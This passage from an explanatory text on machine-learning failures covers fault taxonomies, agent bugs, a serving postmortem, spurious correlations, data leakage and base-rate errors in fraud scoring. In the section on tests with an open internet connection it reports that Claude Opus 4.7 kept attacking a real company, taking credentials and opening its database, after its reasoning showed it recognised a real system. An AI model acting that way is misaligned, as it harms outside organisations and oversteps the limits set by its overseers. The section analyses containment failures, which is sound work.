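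The most common fault on the websites was data in the wrong shape, with 21 cases against 5 in the interviews. Interviewees most often mentioned a missing step in preparing the data, such as scaling the numbers to a common range, with 22 cases against 11 on the websites. A likely reason for the difference is that data in the wrong shape tends to stop the program with an error message, which a programmer can paste into a request for help, while a missing preparation step may only make the model perform worse. One interviewee had loaded data with its channels in the wrong position and called it a silent bug: "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did".

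Some of these 92 types are specification errors rather than implementation errors, such as choosing a loss that doesn't express the goal. The list also leaves out ordinary programming mistakes, which are far more common. Before filtering the items from the GitHub projects, Humbatova and colleagues checked 100 at random and found that 97 were not specific to neural networks.

Researchers still classify faults by this list, as in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) and *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025). The later study includes a small program for recognising handwritten digits that has four faults, including the wrong loss function and a badly chosen step size. Neither of these two would necessarily stop the program.

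Agents add further places for mistakes, because they connect a language model to tools, files and websites. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, gathered 13,602 resolved bug reports and code changes from 40 open-source projects. They drew a sample of 385 in proportion to the types of project, examined each by hand and arrived at 34 types of fault in four groups:

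| Where the fault lies | Faults |
|---|---|
| The infrastructure that the agent runs on | 155 |
| The agent's reasoning and control | 86 |
| Its context and memory | 67 |
| Its tools and connections to other services | 62 |

(The counts add up to 370, not 385.) Almost half of the infrastructure faults (72) came from installing or updating other people's software. Across all four groups, the most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28 percent) and changes in outside software (22 percent). A language model's output varies in form, but the program that receives it requires an exact format. For example, one agent project crashed because a function returned nothing when the next step required a pair of values.

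Most of these faults were easy to see. Only 24 of the 352 symptoms that Shah and colleagues counted were odd behaviour by an agent, such as repeating a step or losing track of a conversation, which often happens without a crash. Silent faults may be more common than this count suggests, because the sample includes only faults that somebody noticed, reported and fixed. The odd behaviour was also harder to trace. Changes in outside software explained 26 of the 28 installation failures, whereas the most common cause of odd behaviour explained only 12 of 24 cases. Of the 145 developers who reviewed the list, 84 percent said it covered the faults they had met. Others suggested additions, including errors of meaning and of coordination between agents, which a program can easily make without crashing.

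### Three faults in Claude's servers

Companies seldom publish the details of such faults in their commercial systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is an exception. It explains why the company's Claude models gave worse answers for several weeks that August and September. The faults were in the software and settings that Anthropic used to run the models, and the models had not changed.

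From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

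An error that affects a small share of requests can affect a large share of users, because each user sends many requests. If 0.8 percent of requests are sent to the wrong server at random, someone who sends 45 requests has about a 30 percent chance (1 − 0.992⁴⁵) of getting at least one bad answer. At a rate of 16 percent, two requests give about the same chance. The actual errors were not random. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too, so some people got bad answers much more often than the averages suggest.

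A wrong setting introduced on 25 August caused the second fault. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the text. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some of the code the models wrote contained obvious mistakes. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

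The third fault was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and picks one at random from the likelier ones. Anthropic's software did parts of this calculation at different levels of precision. In the shorter number format, 0.4012 and 0.4008 both round to 0.4004, so one part of the program could treat two tokens as equally probable while another ranked one higher. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of the selection. Engineers had found this symptom in December 2024 and worked around it. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove what they took to be the cause, and they removed the workaround too. They did not know that the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong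 results. Whether the fault appeared depended on how many requests the chip handled together and whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault in one model, Haiku 3.5, and suspected it in two others. It gave shares of affected traffic only for the routing fault, so the total damage is unclear.

Anthropic tests its models on standard tasks and releases changes to a small group of users first. It admits that these tests did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The routing fault was also hard to detect at first because it affected so few requests. As a rough calculation, suppose a model solves 80 percent of tasks normally and 60 percent on the wrong server. If 0.8 percent of requests are affected, its average falls by 0.16 of a percentage point. The result of a 1,000-task test varies by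 more than a percentage point through chance alone, so engineers would need about 250,000 tasks to distinguish that fall from chance. If 16 percent of requests are affected, the average falls by 3.2 points, which a test of ordinary size has a fair chance of detecting, as long as the test requests pass through the same faulty routing. Anthropic has since said it will run its quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

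Users noticed the problem before the tests detected it. They began complaining in early August, but they reported different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

### Tests with an open internet connection

A configuration error can cause harm beyond a bad answer. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a closed environment. According to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, the models had been told they had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company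 that helped run the tests. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive later said the isolation controls had not been configured.

In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials from a real company and opened a database containing several hundred rows of the company's working data. The earliest incident dated from April, but nobody at Anthropic noticed it until Anthropic checked its records, which it did only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. They involved 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a wider search brought the total to four evaluations, all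 built by the same partner.

Meta had the same problem. In *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Pardesi and Dey (2026) quote Irregular as saying it was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. The attack on Hugging Face had a different cause, since nobody at OpenAI had left a connection open by mistake.

The configuration does not explain everything the models did. In some cases they took the real companies for part of the simulation, as their instructions implied. But Opus 4.7 carried on even though its written reasoning indicated that it had recognised a real system. A better-behaved model might have stopped. Still, a closed connection would have prevented every one of these break-ins whatever the model concluded, and Collin Hogue-Spears, of the security company Black Duck, told SC Media that "a model's own judgement is not a containment control". It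 therefore makes sense to count the break-ins as implementation errors.

### Which checks would have caught these faults

A *unit test* runs one piece of a program on an input and compares the output with a known right answer. For the model with a single number, the test would start at *w* = 1, take one step and check that the result is 1.4. The reversed code returns 0.6, so it would fail within a fraction of a second. Ziegler and his co-authors could have given their reward function one cheerful and one obscene sentence and checked which scored higher. A test with factors of 0.5, 1 and 3 would have exposed the fault in TRL, if the person writing the test knew that each token should keep its own factor.

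Unit tests are much less likely to catch Anthropic's faults. The code that triggered the compiler fault gave correct results on an ordinary processor, so a test run on one would have passed. The routing fault lay in how parts of a large system worked together, and each part might have passed its own test. Finding out that somebody has left a network open requires checking the environment, not testing a function. Before every evaluation, a short program could try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if it connected. This would have taken almost no effort, and it would have prevented more harm than any other check considered here.

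Engineers can also run two implementations on the same inputs and look for differences. This suits the reversed reward especially well, because reorganising code should not change what it does, so the old version's outputs are the right answers for the new one. It also suits the compiler fault, because the ordinary processor and the specialised chip disagreed, as did the fast method and a slower exact one. It is difficult to decide how much disagreement to allow, since different chips round numbers differently even when nothing is wrong. A comparison also fails when both versions contain the same mistake. Anthropic and Meta could have compared their test environments and found no differences, because both had the same fault from the same supplier.

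In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version to a small share of users before everyone else. This works for faults that are obvious once they appear. Thai characters in an English answer, for example, are easy to count, and Anthropic has added an automatic check for them. The method failed to expose the routing fault, which affected 0.8 percent of requests for 24 days before it spread. Those days were in effect an accidental staged release, but nobody drew the right conclusion from them. A small first stage limits the number of people a fault can harm, but it also makes the fault harder to measure. For the reversed reward, the equivalent would have been a short training run while someone was awake to read the output. The break-ins were too rare to show up in a trial of a few dozen runs, but someone who looked for outside connections could have seen that the network was open.

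| Fault | Unit test | Two implementations | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone reads the output |
| Averaged factor in TRL | Yes, if its author knows the formula | Yes | Unlikely |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Unlikely | Only if engineers compare the two kinds of server | No, it went unrecognised for 24 days |
| Stray characters | Unlikely | Possibly | Yes, with an automatic count |
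| Compiler fault | Not on an ordinary processor | Yes | Unlikely |
| Open internet connection | No, but a check of the environment would | Not if both share a supplier | Only if someone looks for connections |

*Rollback*, a return to the previous version, can end a fault before anybody understands it, though it doesn't detect faults. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there anyway. The change that caused the stray characters was not hard to undo, but they lasted eight days because it took that long to identify the change. Rollback is less useful when a model has learned from faulty code. The agency can restore last month's program in minutes, but if its model has adapted to misread incomes, the agency must also restore last month's model or retrain.

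Fixing a system also can't undo what it has already done. Irregular corrected its configuration in a day, but by then Claude had accessed another company's database. If the agency's program had wrongly suspended a family's benefits in April, restoring the old version in July would stop further errors, but the family would still have gone three months without the money.

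## Correlations that mislead

Training keeps any pattern that lowers the average error on past cases, whether or not it reflects a cause. The fraud ring in the benefits agency's old records filed its claims on paper, so a model trained on those records treats paper forms as a sign of fraud. This can happen even if the agency chose a sensible objective and wrote a program without bugs. Its tests will probably miss the problem, because engineers usually test a model on cases from the same records, where the pattern still holds.

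### What the average leaves out

For *n* past cases, let *x*ᵢ be what the model receives about case *i* (a claim or a scan), *y*ᵢ the answer on file and *f*(*x*ᵢ) the model's output. If ℓ is the loss, training looks for the *f* that makes the average error as small as possible:

(1/*n*) × [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + ℓ(*f*(*x*₂), *y*₂) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

Engineers then measure the error on cases they picked at random from the same collection and kept out of training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare a good result to a contract that covers only future cases of the same kind. The formula doesn't include why *x* and *y* go together or where people will use the model.

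Suppose a hospital has scans of 500 sick and 500 healthy patients. It scanned 450 of the sick and 50 of the healthy on a ward machine that leaves a small mark in the corner of the image. A model that classifies patients with marked scans as sick and the rest as healthy is right about 450 patients in each group, so its accuracy is 90 percent. In a second hospital, where every scan has the mark and 10 percent of patients are sick, the same model classifies everyone as sick and its accuracy is 10 percent.

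A model might still rely on the mark even if the same scans contained a clue that worked in both hospitals. Suppose 80 percent of the sick and 20 percent of the healthy have a shadow on the lung, whichever machine scanned them. The shadow multiplies the odds of sickness by 4, and the mark multiplies them by 9. The odds are therefore 9 to 4 for a marked patient without a shadow and 4 to 9 for an unmarked patient with one, so the mark gives the better guess whenever the two clues disagree. A model that makes as few mistakes as possible on these 1,000 patients always follows the mark, although the shadow alone would have given 80 percent accuracy in both hospitals.

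The link between the mark and the disease is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that is strong in the training data but absent in some setting that matters. Researchers call it *shortcut learning* when a model relies on such a pattern instead of the features its makers intended. D'Amour and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous.

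### Pneumonia and asthma

In the best-known case, from the mid-1990s, a project at several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Its most accurate models, neural networks, reached an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted features. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

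Another method in the project produced rules that people could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that one of these rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatics in the data did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked well. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 percent of asthmatics die under intensive care and 25 percent would die at home. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs the 25 percent figure, but a model trained on hospital records learns the 5 percent. If hospitals sent few asthmatics home, the records contain little evidence about the risk there.

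The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks, although the regression had learned the same rule about asthma. The researchers knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but they worried that the networks might also wrongly rate other groups, perhaps pregnant women, as safe, and nobody could read the networks to check. An expert could correct the logistic regression just by changing its weight on asthma.

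Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, which covers 14,199 patients and 46 features. They trained a model that adds up a readable curve for each feature and a readable chart for each of ten pairs of features. Its AUC on 4,352 test patients was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so on this data at least, making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. The model learned the asthma pattern again. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk. The original project had not recognised these two patterns, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that both also come from earlier and more aggressive care.

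### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Misleading correlations are harder to spot in images than in a table of medical facts, where an expert can find the line for asthma. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

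The network could do well on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH just by recognizing which hospital took each one. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2 percent of those from the NIH. If one test X-ray with pneumonia is paired at random with one without, there is a roughly 73 percent chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. In about 25 percent of pairs, both come from the same hospital, and a coin toss ranks half of those correctly. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone would therefore get about 73 + 12.5, or roughly 86 percent, of the pairs right. Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for this rule.

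The researchers trained a separate network to identify whether an image came from Mount Sinai or the NIH, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from each. When they tested the pneumonia network on one hospital at a time, so that knowing the hospital could not help it predict pneumonia, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5 percent of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

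| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, new images from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on X-rays from the same two hospitals and the worse it did on those from Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison, in which the hospitals differed in many ways at once. The Indiana figures are imprecise, though, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

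The original network also scored higher in Indiana (0.815) than networks trained on data from Mount Sinai or the NIH alone (0.756 and 0.725), although there were so few cases that the difference could be chance. So pooling the data may well have improved the network. The danger was that the figure of 0.931 would have given doctors elsewhere far too much confidence in it.

### Answers that leak into the test

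*Data leakage* produces misleading test results in a similar way. It is a spurious link between the inputs and the answers that comes from how people collected, sampled or prepared the data. Suppose the agency's records have a field for repayment plans, which clerks fill in only after an investigator has found fraud. A model that relies on this field will be almost perfect on old claims, in both training and testing, but useless on new ones, where the field is always empty.

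*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gathers reviews from 17 scientific fields that together found leakage in 294 papers. It distinguishes eight types. The crudest is to test a model on the data that trained it. In subtler cases, researchers put different images of the same patient into both the training and test data. One study used a patient's blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. Kapoor and Narayanan also count the X-ray case as leakage, because a test at one hospital can't support a claim about others.

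Kapoor and Narayanan then examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had published their code and data. The four that reported that complex models clearly beat logistic regression were also the four with leakage. Two of them had reused a data set in which missing values had been filled in before the training and test cases were separated, so that each influenced the other. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth.

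By May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* listed 648 papers with leakage problems in 30 fields. The list can't be used to calculate an error rate, because some entries concern a single paper that somebody already suspected. But one review on the list examined 171 papers in law and found such problems in 156. Most of these errors harm nobody directly, but they do harm when somebody relies on the inflated figure. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that leakage has exaggerated the performance of models that predict child maltreatment.

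### Models that pass the same test

In the example of the marked scans, the shortcut was more accurate than the alternative, so a model had to use it to do well in training. D'Amour and colleagues describe a different situation, in which a model without the shortcut would score just as well. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently in other settings, and which one the engineers get depends on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training.

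A simple example is a model of an epidemic with two unknown numbers, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the average time *D* for which that person stays infectious. At the start, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*. Suppose β is 0.3 a day and *D* is 10 days, or β is 0.7 a day and *D* is 2 days. The growth rate is 0.2 a day either way (0.3 − 0.1 or 0.7 − 0.5), so infections double about every three and a half days and the two cases look the same in early case counts. But the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*, where *R* = β*D*, which gives 30 percent in the first case (*R* = 3) and 4.5 percent in the second (*R* = 1.4).

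The same thing happens in much larger models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting numbers. On ordinary photographs, their average accuracy was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

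They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, all the versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The answers had a correlation of 0.7 with the real share of women in each profession in some versions, but only 0.3 in others. An employer who picked a version by its test score would not know how closely its answers followed the gender makeup of each profession.

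As a simple check, the benefits agency could therefore train its model several times with different starting numbers and test each copy on unfamiliar claims. If all the copies fail in the same way, the shortcut probably lowers the error on the old records, and the agency needs different data. If only some fail, the agency can use one that doesn't, probably without losing accuracy on ordinary claims.

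### Goblins in the reward

The models in these cases are old, but the fault also occurs in current ones. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a misleading correlation in the reward for ChatGPT's playful "Nerdy" personality. This optional setting produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its uses of the word, or about 78 times as many per response as in its other responses.

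OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the data sets it examined, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher. Creature words often accompany a playful style, and the reward did not distinguish between the two. In the X-ray case, a comparison with correct diagnoses from another hospital could expose the shortcut, but a test that used the Nerdy reward would have counted the creature words as an improvement.

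The reward applied only to the Nerdy setting, but goblins became more common outside it in nearly the same proportion. OpenAI says that a habit learned in one setting can spread to others, and that reusing replies in training makes this more likely. The company withdrew the setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI gave Codex, its programming tool, a written instruction not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in Willison, 2026).

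The account comes from OpenAI's own investigation, and outsiders can't check the figures. But mentions of goblins fell after the company withdrew the setting, which supports the account. The harm was trivial, and people noticed the goblins because the word is odd. A reward that happened to favour a confident tone, for example, could do more damage before anybody noticed.

### When a correlation is safe to use

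All prediction rests on correlation, so relying on it is not necessarily an error. A falling barometer helps forecasters predict rain even though it does not cause it. A model that could use only known causes would be useless for most tasks.

A correlation is safe to use for a decision if it holds among the cases that still need a decision and continues to hold once people act on it. The barometer meets both conditions, because air pressure and rain are linked in the same way next year as last year, and carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. The ward mark is unsafe to use outside the first hospital, because the probability that a marked patient is sick falls from 90 percent (450 of 500) to 10 percent.

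The asthma rule fails in a hospital because sending asthmatics home would take away the treatment that made the correlation true. In the talk *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the uncorrected pneumonia model is still a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they normally get, and using the forecast doesn't change that care. Nobody can therefore judge a model's correlations without knowing what decision it will inform.

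Some correlations are useless even though they hold everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network can score well by detecting tubes, and this would probably work in any hospital. But the patients who need a diagnosis are those without a tube, and the network might classify them as healthy.

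### Outside tests, deletions and causal methods

The most direct safeguard is to test a model on data from another place or a later date. Kapoor and Narayanan advise researchers to test on the population that their claim is about. Such a test would immediately expose a model's reliance on the ward mark. It is less conclusive when the disease is rare, as in Indiana, where there were only 39 cases and the true AUC could be anywhere between about 0.75 and 0.89. The result also depends on which outside data the engineers choose. The network trained only on Mount Sinai's images had an AUC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and did significantly worse at the NIH, with 0.717, but its score of 0.756 in Indiana was not clearly different from its score at Mount Sinai. A network that detects chest tubes could also pass an outside test at every hospital in the country.

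Engineers can also delete a suspect feature, which is easy in a readable model. But deleting the asthma term only makes the model treat asthmatics like everyone else, when their risk outside hospital is much higher. To correct the model properly, an expert has to supply the right risk from other knowledge. If the engineers instead remove asthma from the data and retrain the model, related features such as wheezing may take its place.

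Deleting the misleading feature is close to hopeless in images. Technicians had placed a metal token in the corner of many X-rays, which helped to identify the hospital. But covering it would have changed little, because Zech and colleagues found that almost three quarters of the regions in an average NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. Balancing the data worked better. A network trained on data with equal pneumonia rates across hospitals did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. However, someone must first guess that the hospital is the problem. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish emergency X-rays from inpatient ones without a single mistake, and the researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

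Causal methods are meant to find the trustworthy patterns without such a guess. One approach mentioned by D'Amour and colleagues compares data from several environments and keeps the patterns that are the same in all of them. Given scans from both hospitals in the earlier example, it would keep the shadow, because its link to disease is the same in both, and reject the mark, because its link to disease differs. But it can only reject patterns that vary among the environments in the data. If every hospital sends asthmatics to intensive care, asthma looks protective in all of them. The surest way to learn what happens to asthmatics at home would be to send some home at random, but Caruana and colleagues note that such an experiment is usually unethical.

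The benefits agency has more freedom. It could investigate 1,000 claims chosen at random, whatever their score, and learn about fraud in kinds of claims its investigators had never checked. If 2 percent of claims are fraudulent and a tenth arrive on paper, the agency would expect to find about 20 frauds, two of them on paper. That might expose a very bad model, but two cases are too few to settle whether paper forms are still a warning sign. The agency would also have made about 980 honest people hand over their bank statements.

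## Probabilities misread or misused

A model with a sensible objective, correct code and reliable correlations can still harm people if somebody misunderstands its probabilities. Suppose 1 percent of the benefits agency's 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and its program flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and 5 percent of the honest ones. An official who knows these last two figures will probably assume that a flagged claim is fraudulent, but most flagged claims are honest.

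### What a flag is worth

The program flags 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims and 5 percent of the 99,000 honest ones, or 4,950. So only about 15 percent of the 5,850 flagged claims are fraudulent. The official has confused the probability that the program flags a fraudulent claim (90 percent) with the probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent (15 percent).

The two differ so much because of the *base rate*, which is how common a condition is before testing. The program is 18 times as likely to flag a fraudulent claim as an honest one (90 percent versus 5 percent), so a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, which is a probability of 15 percent. If one claim in ten were fraudulent, the same flag would be right two times in three. If engineers tested the program on a collection of claims that was half fraudulent, its flags would be right 95 percent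 of the time, and the engineers could not tell from that result alone that only 15 percent of flags would be right in actual use.

The program is still useful, because an investigator would find one fraud in every hundred files opened at random and 15 in every hundred flagged claims. The harm depends on what the agency does to the 85 people flagged wrongly.

### When a score justifies action

Many programs produce a score instead of a plain flag, and a score is easier to use well if it is calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the statistician A. P. Dawid's definition of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for every number *t* between 0 and 1, it rains on about a fraction *t* of the days for which the forecast was *t*. A calibrated score can still be uninformative. If 1% of claims were of the kind a program was looking for,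 it could give every claim a score of 0.01 and be perfectly calibrated, but the scores wouldn't help anyone choose which claims to check.

Let *F* be the cost of acting against an honest claimant and *M* the cost of leaving a fraudulent one alone. If the probability of fraud is *p*, acting costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and not acting costs *pM*. Acting is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

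Suppose a missed fraud costs €900, and a needless request for bank statements costs the claimant and the agency €100 between them. The request is then justified when the probability of fraud exceeds 100/1,000, or 0.1, so a flag that is right 15 percent of the time is enough. If the agency instead stops the payment, an honest family may fall behind on its rent. If that harm costs €8,100, the threshold rises to 8,100/9,000, or 0.9, and the same flag falls far short of justifying the suspension.

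Anyone who sets a threshold therefore judges how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other, even if they don't realise it. Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 makes sense if a needless investigation is about 1.27 times as bad as a missed case. But on the earlier rough estimate, a score of 0.56 meant a probability of only about 9 percent. Investigating at 9 percent makes sense only if a missed case is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. The distribution shift had reversed the city's weighing of the two mistakes without anyone having to decide to change it.

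A much smaller shift can do the same. If fraud at the benefits agency falls from 1 percent to 0.5, the program flags 450 fraudulent claims and 4,975 honest ones, so about 8 percent of its flags are right. That is below the threshold of 0.1, so by the agency's reckoning the letters now cost more than they save, even though the program hasn't changed. The shift may also change the share of fraudulent claims the program flags (90 percent) and the share of honest ones (5 percent), for example if cheats learn which claims attract attention. In that case, correcting the base rate alone won't fix the calculation.

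### The files that nobody opens

An agency could track such changes if it knew which claims were fraudulent, but it usually knows this only for the claims it has checked. Suppose it investigates every flagged claim and no others, and its investigators are always right. They find 900 frauds, and the 100 that the program missed are recorded as honest, so the program appears to have caught every fraud. If the agency trains its next model on these records, the model will give lower scores to claims like the missed 100, because they are labeled honest. Checking unflagged claims would reveal the mistake, but only about one in 940 of those is fraudulent, so finding even a few frauds would take thousands of checks.

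Selective checking can also make identical groups look different. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claims, 200 of them fraudulent. Investigators check 1,500 random claims in the east and find 30 frauds, and check 500 in the west and find 10. If the agency counts unchecked claims as honest, fraud looks three times as common in the east. The next model therefore gives eastern claims higher scores, and the agency makes all 2,000 checks there. Investigators then find 40 frauds in the east and none in the west, which seems to confirm the model.

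Training only on the checked claims would solve this problem, because 2 percent of those were fraudulent in both districts in the first year. This works only because the investigators chose at random which claims to check. Investigators normally pick files that already look suspicious, so fraud is much more common among checked claims than among all claims. This is probably why suspicious cases were so overrepresented in Amsterdam's training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

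### Fraud findings in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people who had received unemployment benefits had committed fraud. Government Technology reports that it did this without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, and that some of the cases went back to 2007.

Many of the findings rested on an average. Employers reported what they had paid a worker over a whole quarter, and the agency spread that sum evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $6,000. Divided by 13, that makes $462 for every week, including the seven in which she truthfully reported no wages, so she appears to have hidden her earnings. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance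 fraud determinations* (2017) states that this practice lay behind 72 percent of the reversals in one batch of re-examined cases, and that the US Department of Labor later disallowed it. (Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged incomes in much the same way.)

The averaging, a specification error, led to a probability error when the agency treated a mismatch in the records as proof of fraud. People who cheat usually produce a mismatch, but so do people with irregular work, people whose employers report late and people who misunderstood a form. The agency's final review found that in most of the reversed cases the claimants had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud.

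Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for cases in which nobody had appealed:

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

About 15 percent of the program's own findings held up, which happens to match the share of guilty people in the worked example. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) had reported an error rate of 93 percent, but that figure came from a review of only some of the cases.

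All the fraud cases from the period, including those that went to appeal, concerned 49,910 people. Bridge Michigan and other outlets put the number of falsely accused at 40,000, which is probably somewhat too high because one person could have several cases. The percentages in the table imply about 44,000 reversed findings, or roughly 32,000 people at the average of 1.36 cases each. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that some of the innocent had faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The agency had to refund more than $20.8 million.

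### Equal scores and unequal errors

Suppose the benefits agency fixes its base rates and thresholds and then wants to treat two groups of claimants alike. It might require that the same share of flagged people be guilty in each group. It might also require equal error rates, so that the program catches the same share of the guilty and wrongly flags the same share of the honest in each group. If fraud is more common in one group than in the other, the agency can't meet both requirements.

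| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent | 100 | 200 |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Honest and flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Guilty share of flagged claimants | 50% | 50% |
| Flagged share of honest claimants | 8.9% | 20% |

In both groups, the program catches 80 percent of the guilty and half of its flags are right. Yet an honest claimant in group B is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. The agency could reduce the wrong flags in group B to 8.9 percent of honest claimants, or about 71 people. But a flag would then be right 69 percent of the time in group B and 50 percent in group A.

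The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *h* the share of guilty people the program catches, *f* the share of honest people it wrongly flags and *v* the guilty share of those it flags. Out of everyone in the group, the program rightly flags *bh* and wrongly flags (1 − *b*)*f*, so *v* = *bh*/(*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Rearranging gives

*f* = *h* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

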